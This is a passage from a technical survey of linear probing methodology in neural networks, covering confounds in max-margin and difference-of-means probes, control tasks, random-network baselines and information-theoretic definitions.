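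In a four-point example, let the first coordinate measure the target and the second the confound. The positive class has the points (1, 1) and (4, −1), and the negative class has (−1, −1) and (−4, 1). The sign of the first coordinate always gives the correct class. The sign of the second is right for two of the four points, no better than chance. Even so, the max-margin direction weights both coordinates equally. The table gives each positive point's distance from the boundary, with a minus sign if the point is on the wrong side.

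| Positive point | Target coordinate only | Max-margin direction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| (4, −1) | 4 | 2.12 |
| (1, −2), not in the training data | 1 | −0.71 |

The margin grows from 1 to 1.41 and training accuracy stays at 100%, so we can't detect the problem from the training score. The probe misclassifies the new point, even though that point has the same target value as (1, 1).

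To see why this happens, start with the direction (1, 0) and turn it by a small angle $\theta$ towards the confound. The distance of (1, 1) from the boundary becomes

$$\cos\theta+\sin\theta\;\approx\;1-\tfrac{\theta^2}{2}+\theta .$$

The target's contribution shrinks by only $\theta^2/2$, while the confound contributes $\theta$, which is much larger when the angle is small. At 10 degrees the distance is already 1.16. The other positive point drops from 4 to 3.77, but it has distance to spare. The general proof by Kumar and colleagues does the same in any number of dimensions, with the classifier

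$$c_\alpha(h)=\alpha\,(w\cdot h_t)+\lVert w\rVert\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;(\hat\epsilon\cdot h_c).$$

Here $w$ is the weight vector of the clean classifier and $\hat\epsilon$ is a unit vector that separates the margin points. The weights have the same length for every $\alpha$, so the margins are comparable. For $\alpha$ slightly below 1, every margin point is farther from the boundary, and the other points stay far enough from it.

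The third assumption is easy to meet, perhaps too easy. Kumar and colleagues prove that it is necessary as well as sufficient when the target has a single coordinate. A clean classifier on one coordinate usually has only one or two margin points, and among thousands of other coordinates some direction will almost always separate two points by chance. Taken literally, the lemma implies that nearly every max-margin probe puts some weight outside the target's coordinate, even when the dataset has no meaningful confound. The lemma doesn't quantify this weight. If the second coordinate in the example were a tenth as large, its weight would be a tenth of the target's, so confounds that the network encodes strongly are the greatest concern.

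### The best readout is not the encoding direction

Weight on a coordinate that carries no information about the target is not always a fault. Suppose that

$$h_1=y+n,\qquad h_2=n,$$

where $y$ is the target and $n$ is noise that has nothing to do with it. The second coordinate alone is useless for predicting $y$. But $h_1-h_2=y$ exactly, so the best readout gives both coordinates equally large weights. The *encoding direction*, the way the activations move when $y$ changes, is (1, 0), whereas the *readout direction* is (1, −1).

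In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) imagined one sensor that picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another that picks up only the heartbeat. They worried that a surgeon who took large classifier weights as a map of brain function might cut in the wrong place. In their second example, the two classes have the same average on the second channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The optimal classifier still gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The first channel alone correlates with the class label at 0.83, the second at 0.04 and the weighted combination at 0.92.

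Haufe and colleagues call the readout direction a filter and the encoding direction a pattern, and they show how to get from one to the other. For a single probe with score $\hat s=w^\top h$, the pattern is

$$a=\frac{\Sigma_h\,w}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat s)}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(h,\hat s)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat s)},$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. With $w=(1,-1)$ in the example above, the noise cancels and the formula returns $a=(1,0)$, as it should. The pattern is no cure for confounds, however. It includes everything that varies together with the score, and a confound does that too.

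So a large weight doesn't establish either that a coordinate encodes the target or that the probe relies on a confound. The four training points show how hard it is to tell these cases apart. A least-squares probe fits their labels, +1 and −1, perfectly with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, since $0.4+0.6=1$ and $4\times0.4-0.6=1$. The probe uses the second coordinate to cancel unwanted variation in the first, and gives the second the larger weight. It still misclassifies (1, −2), because that point doesn't follow the relationship between the coordinates in the training data.

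Readout directions can also be unstable. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each of its probes five times, on overlapping parts of the data, and compared the two least similar versions. Their weights had a median cosine of only 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.99 for the patterns and the differences of means. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of networks that solve puzzles, several maze probes were 78 to 85% accurate, but their directions changed from one random seed to the next. A stable direction can still be wrong, because an average over a few hundred examples is stable whether the target or a confound dominates it.

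### Logistic regression or the difference of means

The two common probes differ in how much attention they give to each training example. The difference of means counts every example in a class equally. For logistic regression with the penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, setting the slope of the loss to zero gives

$$w=\frac{1}{2\lambda}\sum_i (y_i-p_i)\,h_i ,$$

so each example counts in proportion to the probe's error on it. If the penalty is very strong, all the probabilities $p_i$ stay near one half, and with balanced classes the sum points along the difference of means. If the penalty is very weak and the classes are separable, the examples near the boundary dominate and the direction approaches the max-margin one. The two methods are, in this sense, the ends of one scale.

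On the four training points, the class averages are (2.5, 0) and (−2.5, 0), so the difference of means ignores the confound and classifies (1, −2) correctly. It also recovers the encoding direction in the noise example, but is a poor detector there. If $y$ is $\pm1$ and $n$ has a standard deviation of 2, the sign of $h_1$ matches $y$ only 69% of the time, while the sign of $h_1-h_2$ always does. This may partly explain why, for deception, Bajwa and Poesio steered best with the difference of means but detected best with logistic regression. It does not explain why they found the reverse for sycophancy.

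The comparison changes when the confound really does correlate with the target. Let $h_1=y+e_1$ and $h_2=c+e_2$, where $y$ and $c$ take the values $\pm1$ equally often and have correlation $\rho$, and let the independent noise terms $e_1$ and $e_2$ have variances $s_1$ and $s_2$. The weight on the confound, relative to the weight on the target, is

$$\text{difference of means: }\ \rho,\qquad\qquad \text{least squares: }\ \frac{\rho\,s_1}{1+s_2-\rho^2}.$$

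If target and confound agree on 95% of the examples, $\rho=0.9$, and the difference of means gives the confound 0.9 times the target's weight, however many examples there are. Least squares, which behaves much like logistic regression here, gives the confound no weight if the target's coordinate has no noise. If both coordinates have noise variance 0.25 ($s_1=s_2=0.25$), the confound gets 0.51 times the target's weight. If the target's coordinate is much noisier than the confound's ($s_1=1$, $s_2=0.1$), the confound gets 3.1 times the target's weight, which is far worse than with the difference of means.

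These formulas assume unlimited data. With 100 examples, only about five would contradict the confound, which gives a classifier little to learn from. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for everyday objects on ResNet-50 and found that the difference of means was accurate with few examples but didn't improve with more, while classifiers kept improving. They suggest that a single counterexample among 100 positive images barely moves an average, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit it.

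The difference of means largely excludes features that are unrelated to the target on average. Logistic regression can exclude a correlated feature if the network encodes the target cleanly and the data contain enough counterexamples. Neither method excludes a confound that appears in every positive example.

*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) computed difference-of-means directions for six properties by modifying prompts, and all six were dominated by one shared signal, roughly "someone has modified this prompt". Trained probes for the same properties had almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.05 in Qwen3-235B. The probes may have found structure specific to each property, as the paper argues, but the low cosine is weak evidence for this because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost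 perpendicular.

### Scoring a finished probe

Because neither method guarantees a clean direction, some researchers test the finished probe with scores other than accuracy. Kumar and colleagues propose a *spuriousness score*. It uses accuracy on the examples where target and confound disagree, and compares the probe with a clean one, trained only on examples that share a single value of the confound:

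$$\psi=\left|1-\frac{A_{\text{disagree}}}{A^{*}_{\text{disagree}}}\right| .$$

If the probe gets 60% of these examples right and the clean probe gets 90%, the score is 0.33. The score divides by the clean probe's accuracy in case these examples are simply hard. It requires labels for the confound, so it can only confirm a confound the researcher already suspects.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues looked for signs that probes rely on spurious correlations, without choosing a confound in advance. They trained a probe for each of 148 objects, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. For each object, they then collected 50 images without it that the probe had wrongly accepted, and trained a second probe to tell these false positives from ordinary negative images. Although the second probes had never been trained on images of their objects, they recognised them with 74% accuracy, compared with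 81% for the original probes. The average cosine similarity between the two probes was 0.62.

They conclude that the original probes owe much of their accuracy to spurious correlations. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the first probe chose the training images for the second. Images that score highly along a direction differ, on average, from other images along that direction, so the second probe would partly recover the first one's direction even if that direction were flawless. The false alarms might also show donkeys rather than empty pastures.

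Their other tests are more direct. In one, they paste each object onto a random background and measure accuracy again. In another, they calculate what share of the positive contributions to a linear probe's score comes from inside the object's outline. This is possible because an image network's activations form a grid over the picture, and the probe's score is a sum over the grid cells. The table compares four kinds of probe. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

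| Probe | Accuracy | Accuracy with new backgrounds | Share of evidence inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 |
| Trained to match object outlines | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
| The same, with equal weights at every position | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |

A researcher who judged the probes by ordinary accuracy would choose logistic regression over the two that do best on new backgrounds. All four probes do poorly on the second test, but some of the drop in accuracy may be due to the network, which might not recognise a horse in a random scene either. The score in the last column depends on the size of the object. If the object fills 16% of the picture, a probe that spreads its evidence evenly scores 0.16. The numbers are therefore useful mainly for comparing probes on the same images.

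A fourth score measures how much the probe's output moves when the image changes in a way that shouldn't matter. If $\Delta h$ is the change in activations after, for example, mirroring the picture, and $v$ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, the robustness is

$$R=1-\text{average of }\frac{|v\cdot\Delta h|}{\lVert\Delta h\rVert}.$$

For new backgrounds, the score was 0.938 for logistic regression and 0.908 for the difference of means. With 4,096 activations, a random direction would score about 0.99, so a high score is little evidence that a probe is good, although a low score can reveal a bad one.

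Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also mapped which parts of each picture raised the probe's score. The car probe responded to stretches of road. The building probe often responded to the upper corners of the image, possibly because it was detecting sky, and few people would have thought to list those corners as a confound in advance.

### Taking a probe apart

Researchers can't map a language model probe onto a picture, so they have tried to break the probe's direction into parts that a person can understand. The simplest method is to pass the direction through the model's output layer and list the words it would make more likely. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tried this on probes that detect important reasoning steps. At every layer, the lists consisted of unrelated words and fragments such as "accommodating", "imaginative" and "circul".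 This shows only that the probes' directions don't correspond to particular output words. The probes may still have learned something sensible.

Leask and Al Moubayed instead rewrite a probe direction as a weighted sum of as few as 10 of the model's own activations, without losing performance on the task. The formula for logistic regression already expresses the direction as a sum over training examples, but a sum with hundreds of terms explains little. With ten terms, the probe's score becomes a comparison between the new input and ten known inputs,

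$$w^\top h=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\alpha_i\,(h_i^\top h),$$

and a researcher can read those ten and look for what they share. What they share may of course be the confound, and it still takes a person to notice.

Another approach is to penalise $\sum_j|w_j|$ instead of $\sum_j w_j^2$, which forces most of the weights to zero, and to study the few neurons that remain. But correlated neurons are interchangeable. If two neurons always have the same activation, a weight of 1 on either, or 0.5 on each, gives the same predictions and the same penalty, so the choice is arbitrary. The squared penalty splits the weight evenly.

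In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for "hallucination neurons", whose activity supposedly indicates that a model is making things up. On biomedical questions, a probe that used only 8 of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.974. But across three datasets, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with a neuron the probe had left out. When Cavus and colleagues switched to the squared penalty, at most a quarter of the selected neurons ranked among the most important. The selected neurons are good detectors, but there is little reason to single them out as the model's hallucination neurons.

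### Do sparse autoencoders help?

Sparse autoencoders seemed well suited to this problem. These are separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of living rooms. A probe built on such features would have labelled inputs, so a researcher could delete any that looked irrelevant.

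Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression on the features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activation differed most between the classes. They compared these classifiers with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

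When many methods are tested on many datasets, some sparse-autoencoder probe will win somewhere by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the best method for each dataset using validation data, then measured its performance on test data. They compared the results with and without sparse-autoencoder probes among the options. With plentiful, balanced data, they chose such a probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding these probes made test performance slightly worse on average. Adding them also brought no overall gain when training data were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, the sparse-autoencoder probe did no better when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

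The last result is surprising, because understandable features ought to help most there. To test whether confounds were to blame, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight features by relevance in three of the datasets, and removed the least relevant. This raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of them, much less than the probes had lost on the new inputs. The bigger problem was that even relevant features were narrow. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A feature's label can thus be correct for the texts someone has checked and wrong for others, which is the same problem probes have.

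Sparse autoencoders revealed some confounds. In a dataset of texts written by either a person or ChatGPT, a single feature classified the texts with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops. The machine-written texts tended to end with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. However, when Kantamneni and colleagues ran the ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, they found that it too responded most strongly to punctuation. Running a probe over unrelated text and reading the top results takes little effort and doesn't require a sparse autoencoder.

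The features still have one advantage in principle, because they can split a probe into several separate influences, while the top results of an ordinary probe tend to show only the strongest. The study also covers only the sparse autoencoders available at the time. Across eight designs from 2023 and 2024, newer ones did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

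### Tracing a probe's score back to the input

Decomposing a direction shows what it consists of at one layer, but not how the network produced the score. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, adapted circuit tracing to this question. Circuit tracing substitutes sparse features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, for the parts of a language model that are hardest to analyse, then measures how strongly each feature influences later ones. Researchers normally trace backwards from the model's next word, but Palit and colleagues start from the probe's score.

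They applied the method to four probes on Gemma 2 2B. For toxicity, much of the score came from two features in the first layer, one for insults about a person's intelligence and one for expletives and slurs. The other three probes depended on stranger things:

- For sentiment, the most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases but responded almost equally to positive and negative film reviews. It seems to detect that the text is a film review.
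- For reasoning, one feature appeared for 71 of the prompts that required several steps and for none of the prompts that required simple recall. It responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", in other words to the wording of the question.
- For truthfulness, a leading feature responds to place names, which figure in false statements in the dataset such as "The Capital of France is Berlin".

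Palit and colleagues then removed the features that mattered only for the toxicity probe. The probe's score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the model's next word stayed the same. When they instead removed the features that mattered only for the next word, the word always changed and the score hardly moved. They describe this as a separation between what a model knows and what it says. That reading is too generous to the probes, given what some of these features detect. The separation also results partly from how the features were chosen, because each set contains only features that the other trace left out.

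They also found that the shape of a probe's circuit predicts the probe's accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across concepts and layers, and suggest using this shape to judge how well a model has encoded a concept. But a confound can inflate accuracy, so a circuit for film reviews or place names could have a shape as good as that of a circuit for the target concept.

The traces are more useful for suggesting possible confounds to test. For example, the reasoning probe can be tested on simple recall questions that offer a choice between two things, and on multi-step questions that don't. If its output depends on the wording rather than the number of steps, the trace has led to a confound that no one had thought to control for.

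## Probes that learn the task themselves

The probes discussed so far scored well because they picked up some signal in the activations, even if it was the wrong one. But a probe can also score well by memorising answers in its own weights, which often number in the thousands.

### More dimensions than examples

If three points on a sheet of paper don't lie on one line, there are eight ways to label them positive or negative, and a straight line can separate the two groups in every case. Four points at the corners of a square have 16 labellings, and a straight line can separate the groups in all but two. In those two, diagonally opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners have different labels.

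With $d$ activations per example, a flat surface can separate any labelling of up to $d+1$ examples. To see why, put the activations of $n$ examples into a matrix $H$, one row per example, and look for weights that reproduce the labels exactly:

$$Hw+b\,\mathbf 1=y,\qquad y_i=\pm1 .$$

This gives $n$ equations with $d+1$ unknowns. If $n\le d+1$ and the examples are in general position (no unlucky alignments, like three points on one line), a solution exists for every $y$, even one chosen by coin flips. With 4,096 activations, this holds for up to 4,097 such examples. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a flat surface can still separate exactly half of all labellings of $2(d+1)$ examples, here 8,194. The deception dataset has only 612 examples (306 facts, each used twice), so we can't learn anything about the network from perfect training accuracy on it.

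How many examples would be enough? Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, tried to answer this with a standard bound from learning theory. If a probe is one of $|\mathcal F|$ possible probes and has $n$ training examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its accuracy is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}}$$

of the best possible. For 4,096 activations, they calculate that 40,000 examples keep this gap below five points. However, they count $2^{32}\times4{,}097$ possible probes, because each of the 4,097 weights can take $2^{32}$ values. The possibilities multiply from weight to weight, so the number should be $2^{32\times4{,}097}$, and the same formula then requires about 73 million examples. Probes do well with far fewer in practice, but the bound doesn't explain why. Researchers have to measure accuracy on held-out examples.

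### Held-out accuracy and memorised words

Testing a probe on held-out examples shows whether it has memorised coin flips, since its accuracy will then be 50%, but not whether it has memorised words, because the same words occur in the training and test sentences. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, measured how accurate memorising words can be in part-of-speech tagging, where each word gets one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. They found that a lookup table that gives every word its most frequent tag from the training data is right 89.9% of the time on new text. A probe that can recognise the current word from the activations could therefore reach about 90% even if the network had learned nothing about grammar.

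Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how well a probe can do this. For part-of-speech tagging, it works as follows:

1. Give every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn so that each tag is about as common as in the real data. "Dog" might become a preposition.
2. Apply that tag to every occurrence of the word, in training and test sentences alike, whatever the context.
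3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract its held-out accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the *selectivity*.

The random tags follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can only predict them by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. It has no basis for predicting the tags of words that never occurred in training.

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a leading language model in 2018. The table gives their results for ELMo's first layer, in percent.

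| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, switches off random units during training. The larger network's selectivity was still 4.1 with dropout. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

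Probes with a hidden layer also wrongly tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name more often than linear probes did. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probes detected the plural ending and the proper name separately and then combined them, though the network itself may never combine them.

Selectivity also reversed a comparison between ELMo's two layers. A linear probe was more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%), so earlier studies had concluded that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which gives a probe on that layer a shortcut.

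This is plausible, but selectivity only measures what a probe could have memorised. A probe has to memorise random tags, but it may be able to predict real tags from grammatical information that the network has already computed. A selectivity of 26 therefore doesn't mean that 26 points of the accuracy come from the network. The control also assumes that finding information differs from learning the task, which some researchers deny.

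In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) applied the control to 25 models, from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B. For inflection, such as tense or number, selectivity stayed between 0.4 and 0.6 (on a scale from 0 to 1). For the lexeme, the dictionary form behind "walked" or "walks", it was close to zero, although linear probes on the early layers of the English models were 80 to 100% accurate. Li and Subramani take this to mean that most of the accuracy comes from surface correlations. But a word's form almost always determines its lexeme, so the real task, like the control, amounts to memorising a label for each word. The control therefore can't separate memorisation from representation when the target is the identity of the word.

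### Shuffled labels are a weaker control

Many recent studies instead shuffle the labels example by example. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for 13 language models on a task with three classes. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 on the real labels and from 0.326 to 0.341 on the shuffled ones. We would expect such uniform scores on shuffled labels even from probes that rely entirely on memorised words. If "dog" gets a new random label at each occurrence, remembering the old ones doesn't help on the test set, so accuracy falls to chance.

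Some studies draw stronger conclusions from this control than it supports. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026), which cites Hewitt and Liang for the control, takes an AUROC of about 0.5 on shuffled labels as confirmation that its probes detect genuine knowledge rather than features of the wording. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the wording, so a probe that had learned only the wording would have scored about 0.5 too.

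*Reasoning Theater* (2026) used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from its reasoning. The attention probe was 87.98% accurate, compared with 31.85% for a linear probe. The attention probe scored at chance on random labels, and the paper concludes from this that it reads out information and performs no extra computation. But a probe that worked out the answer itself, for instance by adding up mentions of each option across the reasoning, would also fail on random labels, because they can't be computed from the reasoning.

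Shuffling the labels tests whether the score depends on them at all, or whether it comes from class balance or the fitting procedure. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the test this way, and *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) adds that it can't rule out other confounds.

A more informative version keeps some of the structure. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probed for categories of word meaning and shuffled labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length and capitalisation. A probe that relies on these properties keeps most of its score after such a shuffle, so the control is harder to beat. Hewitt and Liang's control goes further by giving every occurrence of a word the same random label. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to extend this control to properties of whole sentences. For a truth probe, one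 could give each city a random label and test on new sentences about the same cities.

### Probing a network that has learned nothing

The other common control keeps the real labels and replaces the network with an untrained copy. Zhang and Bowman did this with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard in language processing before transformers. Their probes had a hidden layer of 1,000 units. The table gives the probes' part-of-speech accuracy, in percent, on the best layer of each network.

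| | All probe training data | 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained language model | 97.0 | 94.8 |
| Untrained network | 93.7 | 74.5 |
| Lookup table | 89.9 | 81.8 |

Training the network raises the probe's accuracy by only about three points when the probe learns from all the data, but by 20 points when it learns from 1% of it. With that 1%, the probe on the untrained network does worse than the lookup table. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe memorises combinations of neighbouring words and their tags, which requires many examples. To test this, they trained probes to name a neighbouring word, and the probes did better on untrained networks than on any trained one.

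An untrained network does well because random weights mix up the input without destroying it. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a random matrix $R$ with at least as many outputs as inputs. With probability one, $R$ then has a left inverse $R^{+}$, so that $R^{+}R=I$. For any linear readout $w$ of the input, the direction $v=(R^{+})^\top w$ gives

$$v^\top(Rx)=w^\top R^{+}Rx=w^\top x .$$

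A linear probe can therefore read anything from this random layer that it can read from the input. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) found an example in networks that learn arithmetic. Linear classifiers perfectly predicted remainders that depend on a number's last few digits, whether they used a trained encoder, a random encoder or the raw digits. Only targets that combine several digit positions, such as the leading digit of the result, distinguished the trained network.

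Transformers show the same effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared probes on BERT with probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT scored far above chance, but none did significantly better than those on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack the information, because much of it is already available from the individual words.

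Sparse autoencoders are vulnerable too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A language model then wrote descriptions of the features, and in many settings these descriptions predicted the features' activity about equally well for trained and random models. But the random models' features tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens and did not become more abstract in later layers.

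What a comparison with a randomised network tests depends on which parts are randomised. For a probe that predicts the coordinates of places from their names, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* kept Pythia-160m's trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The probe reached an $R^2$ of about 0.45 on the embeddings alone, 0.38 after the random layers, and slightly more than the embeddings' score after the trained layers. This comparison isolates what the later layers add. Randomising the embeddings as well would have tested whether the model had learned any geography at all. One random copy is also not enough, because results vary between copies. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), two random copies of the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 at most, which is as large as many of the gains that researchers attribute to training.

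Probes can score about the same on a trained network and a random one even when training has taught the network something. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs molecules. The probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so the probes had missed whatever it had learned.

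Sometimes a linear probe fails because of how its target is defined. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) probed Othello-GPT, a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far. Linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty did only marginally better on the trained network than on a random one, which suggested that the network had no simple linear representation of the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours" from the viewpoint of the player to move, and linear probes reached high accuracy by layer 4. If $m=\pm1$ stands for mine or yours and $t=\pm1$ for whose turn it is, the colour of a disc is the product $m\,t$. The four combinations of $m$ and $t$ are the corners of a square, and diagonally opposite corners have the same colour,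 so no straight line can separate the two colours.

### When the two controls disagree

Hewitt and Liang assume that only the probe can learn random tags, since no network could have represented them in advance. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption by running the control on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and on a copy with random weights. They compared two ordinary probes with a learned prompt, a series of trained vectors placed before the text to make the frozen model itself output the tag. The table gives accuracy in percent.

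| Method | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Random weights, real tags | Random weights, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Learned prompt | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Accuracy on random tags depends on the network as well as the probe's capacity. When a random network replaces the trained one, this accuracy drops for all three methods, and almost to zero for the learned prompt. The two controls also rank the learned prompt differently. It looks like the worst choice by selectivity, where it scores lowest of the three methods (19.8, compared with 40.8 for the linear probe), but the best by the random-network control, because it learns least from a random network.

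Selectivity therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can identify words from the activations. This makes ELMo's layers harder to compare, because a layer that discards word identity has higher selectivity even if it represents grammar no better. Comparing two probes on the same activations is safer.

### Confounds that pass both controls

Neither control was designed to catch a real feature that is correlated with the target. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) discusses probes meant to detect whether a model saw a text during training. In several popular test sets, the unseen texts are newer, so they differ in topic and style, and a classifier can separate the two groups without using the model. A probe that detects a text's date would still fall to chance on shuffled labels, because shuffling also breaks the link between label and date.

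Comparison with an untrained network would expose some of this problem, since a linear probe can read many topical words from random activations. It would not expose confounds that a network learns to compute. Language models are trained to predict likely text, so a truth probe that actually reads likelihood could be more accurate on the trained model than on any randomly initialised copy. It could also have high selectivity, because likelihood depends on the whole sentence and can't be memorised word by word.

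High selectivity makes it less likely that the probe merely memorised words. If the probe also scores clearly higher on the trained network than on many copies with random weights, the trained weights contribute something to the score. What they contribute may still be a confound, and neither control tests whether the network uses it.

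## What it means for activations to contain information

Researchers often say that activations contain information about a target, usually because a probe predicts the target well. Information theory gives this phrase an exact meaning, but under that meaning nearly every layer of a language model contains the same information, even if the model is untrained. More useful definitions account for the kind of predictor that has to extract the information.

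### Mutual information and the best probe

The *entropy* of a target $Y$ measures how uncertain its value is:

$$H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 95% of the time has 0.29 bits. The conditional entropy $H(Y\mid A)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations $A$. *Mutual information* is the reduction in uncertainty:

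$$I(Y;A)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A).$$

Computing it requires the true probability $p$ of each target value given the activations, which nobody knows. A probe supplies only an estimate $q$ of that probability. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that this is enough for a lower bound. The probe's cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log_2 q$ for the correct answers, splits into two parts:

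$$H_q(Y\mid A)=H(Y\mid A)+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence in the second part is zero if the probe's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. The cross-entropy therefore can't be lower than the true conditional entropy, and

$$I(Y;A)\;\ge\;H(Y)-H_q(Y\mid A).$$

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the entropy of English part-of-speech tags at 3.61 bits. Their probe on a multilingual version of BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so the activations contain at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag.

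A more accurate probe brings the bound closer to the true mutual information, so the best probe for estimating it is the most accurate one available, whether simple or complex. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 neural networks for each estimate and kept the best. They call the distinction between finding linguistic structure and merely learning the task a false dichotomy, because on this view the two are the same. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since people have to memorise words too.

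### Why every layer contains the same amount

The data-processing inequality says that no function $f$ can add information:

$$I(Y;f(A))\le I(Y;A).$$

Anyone who has $A$ can compute $f(A)$, so being told $f(A)$ can't teach them anything new. Activations are a function of the input $X$, so they can't contain more about the target than the input does. If different inputs always produce different activations, the input is also a function of the activations. The inequality then holds in the other direction too, and

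$$I(Y;A)=I(Y;X).$$

Pimentel and colleagues proved this for BERT, assuming that no two words in different contexts get identical activations. The result makes mutual information a strange measure of what a network has learned. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that a list giving every sentence its own serial number contains as much information about grammar as BERT's activations do.

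Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, replaced the assumption with a proof for decoder-only transformers, the kind behind most chatbots. They treat the squared distance between two different prompts' last-token activations as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because some weights give the two prompts different activations. Random initial weights therefore do so with probability one. Gradient descent preserves this result because its steps never map a set of weights with volume into a set without volume.

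They also compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike in any model or layer. An algorithm that tries out tokens until the network reproduces the observed activations recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error. (The result concerns text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that transformers are not invertible for arbitrary numerical inputs.)

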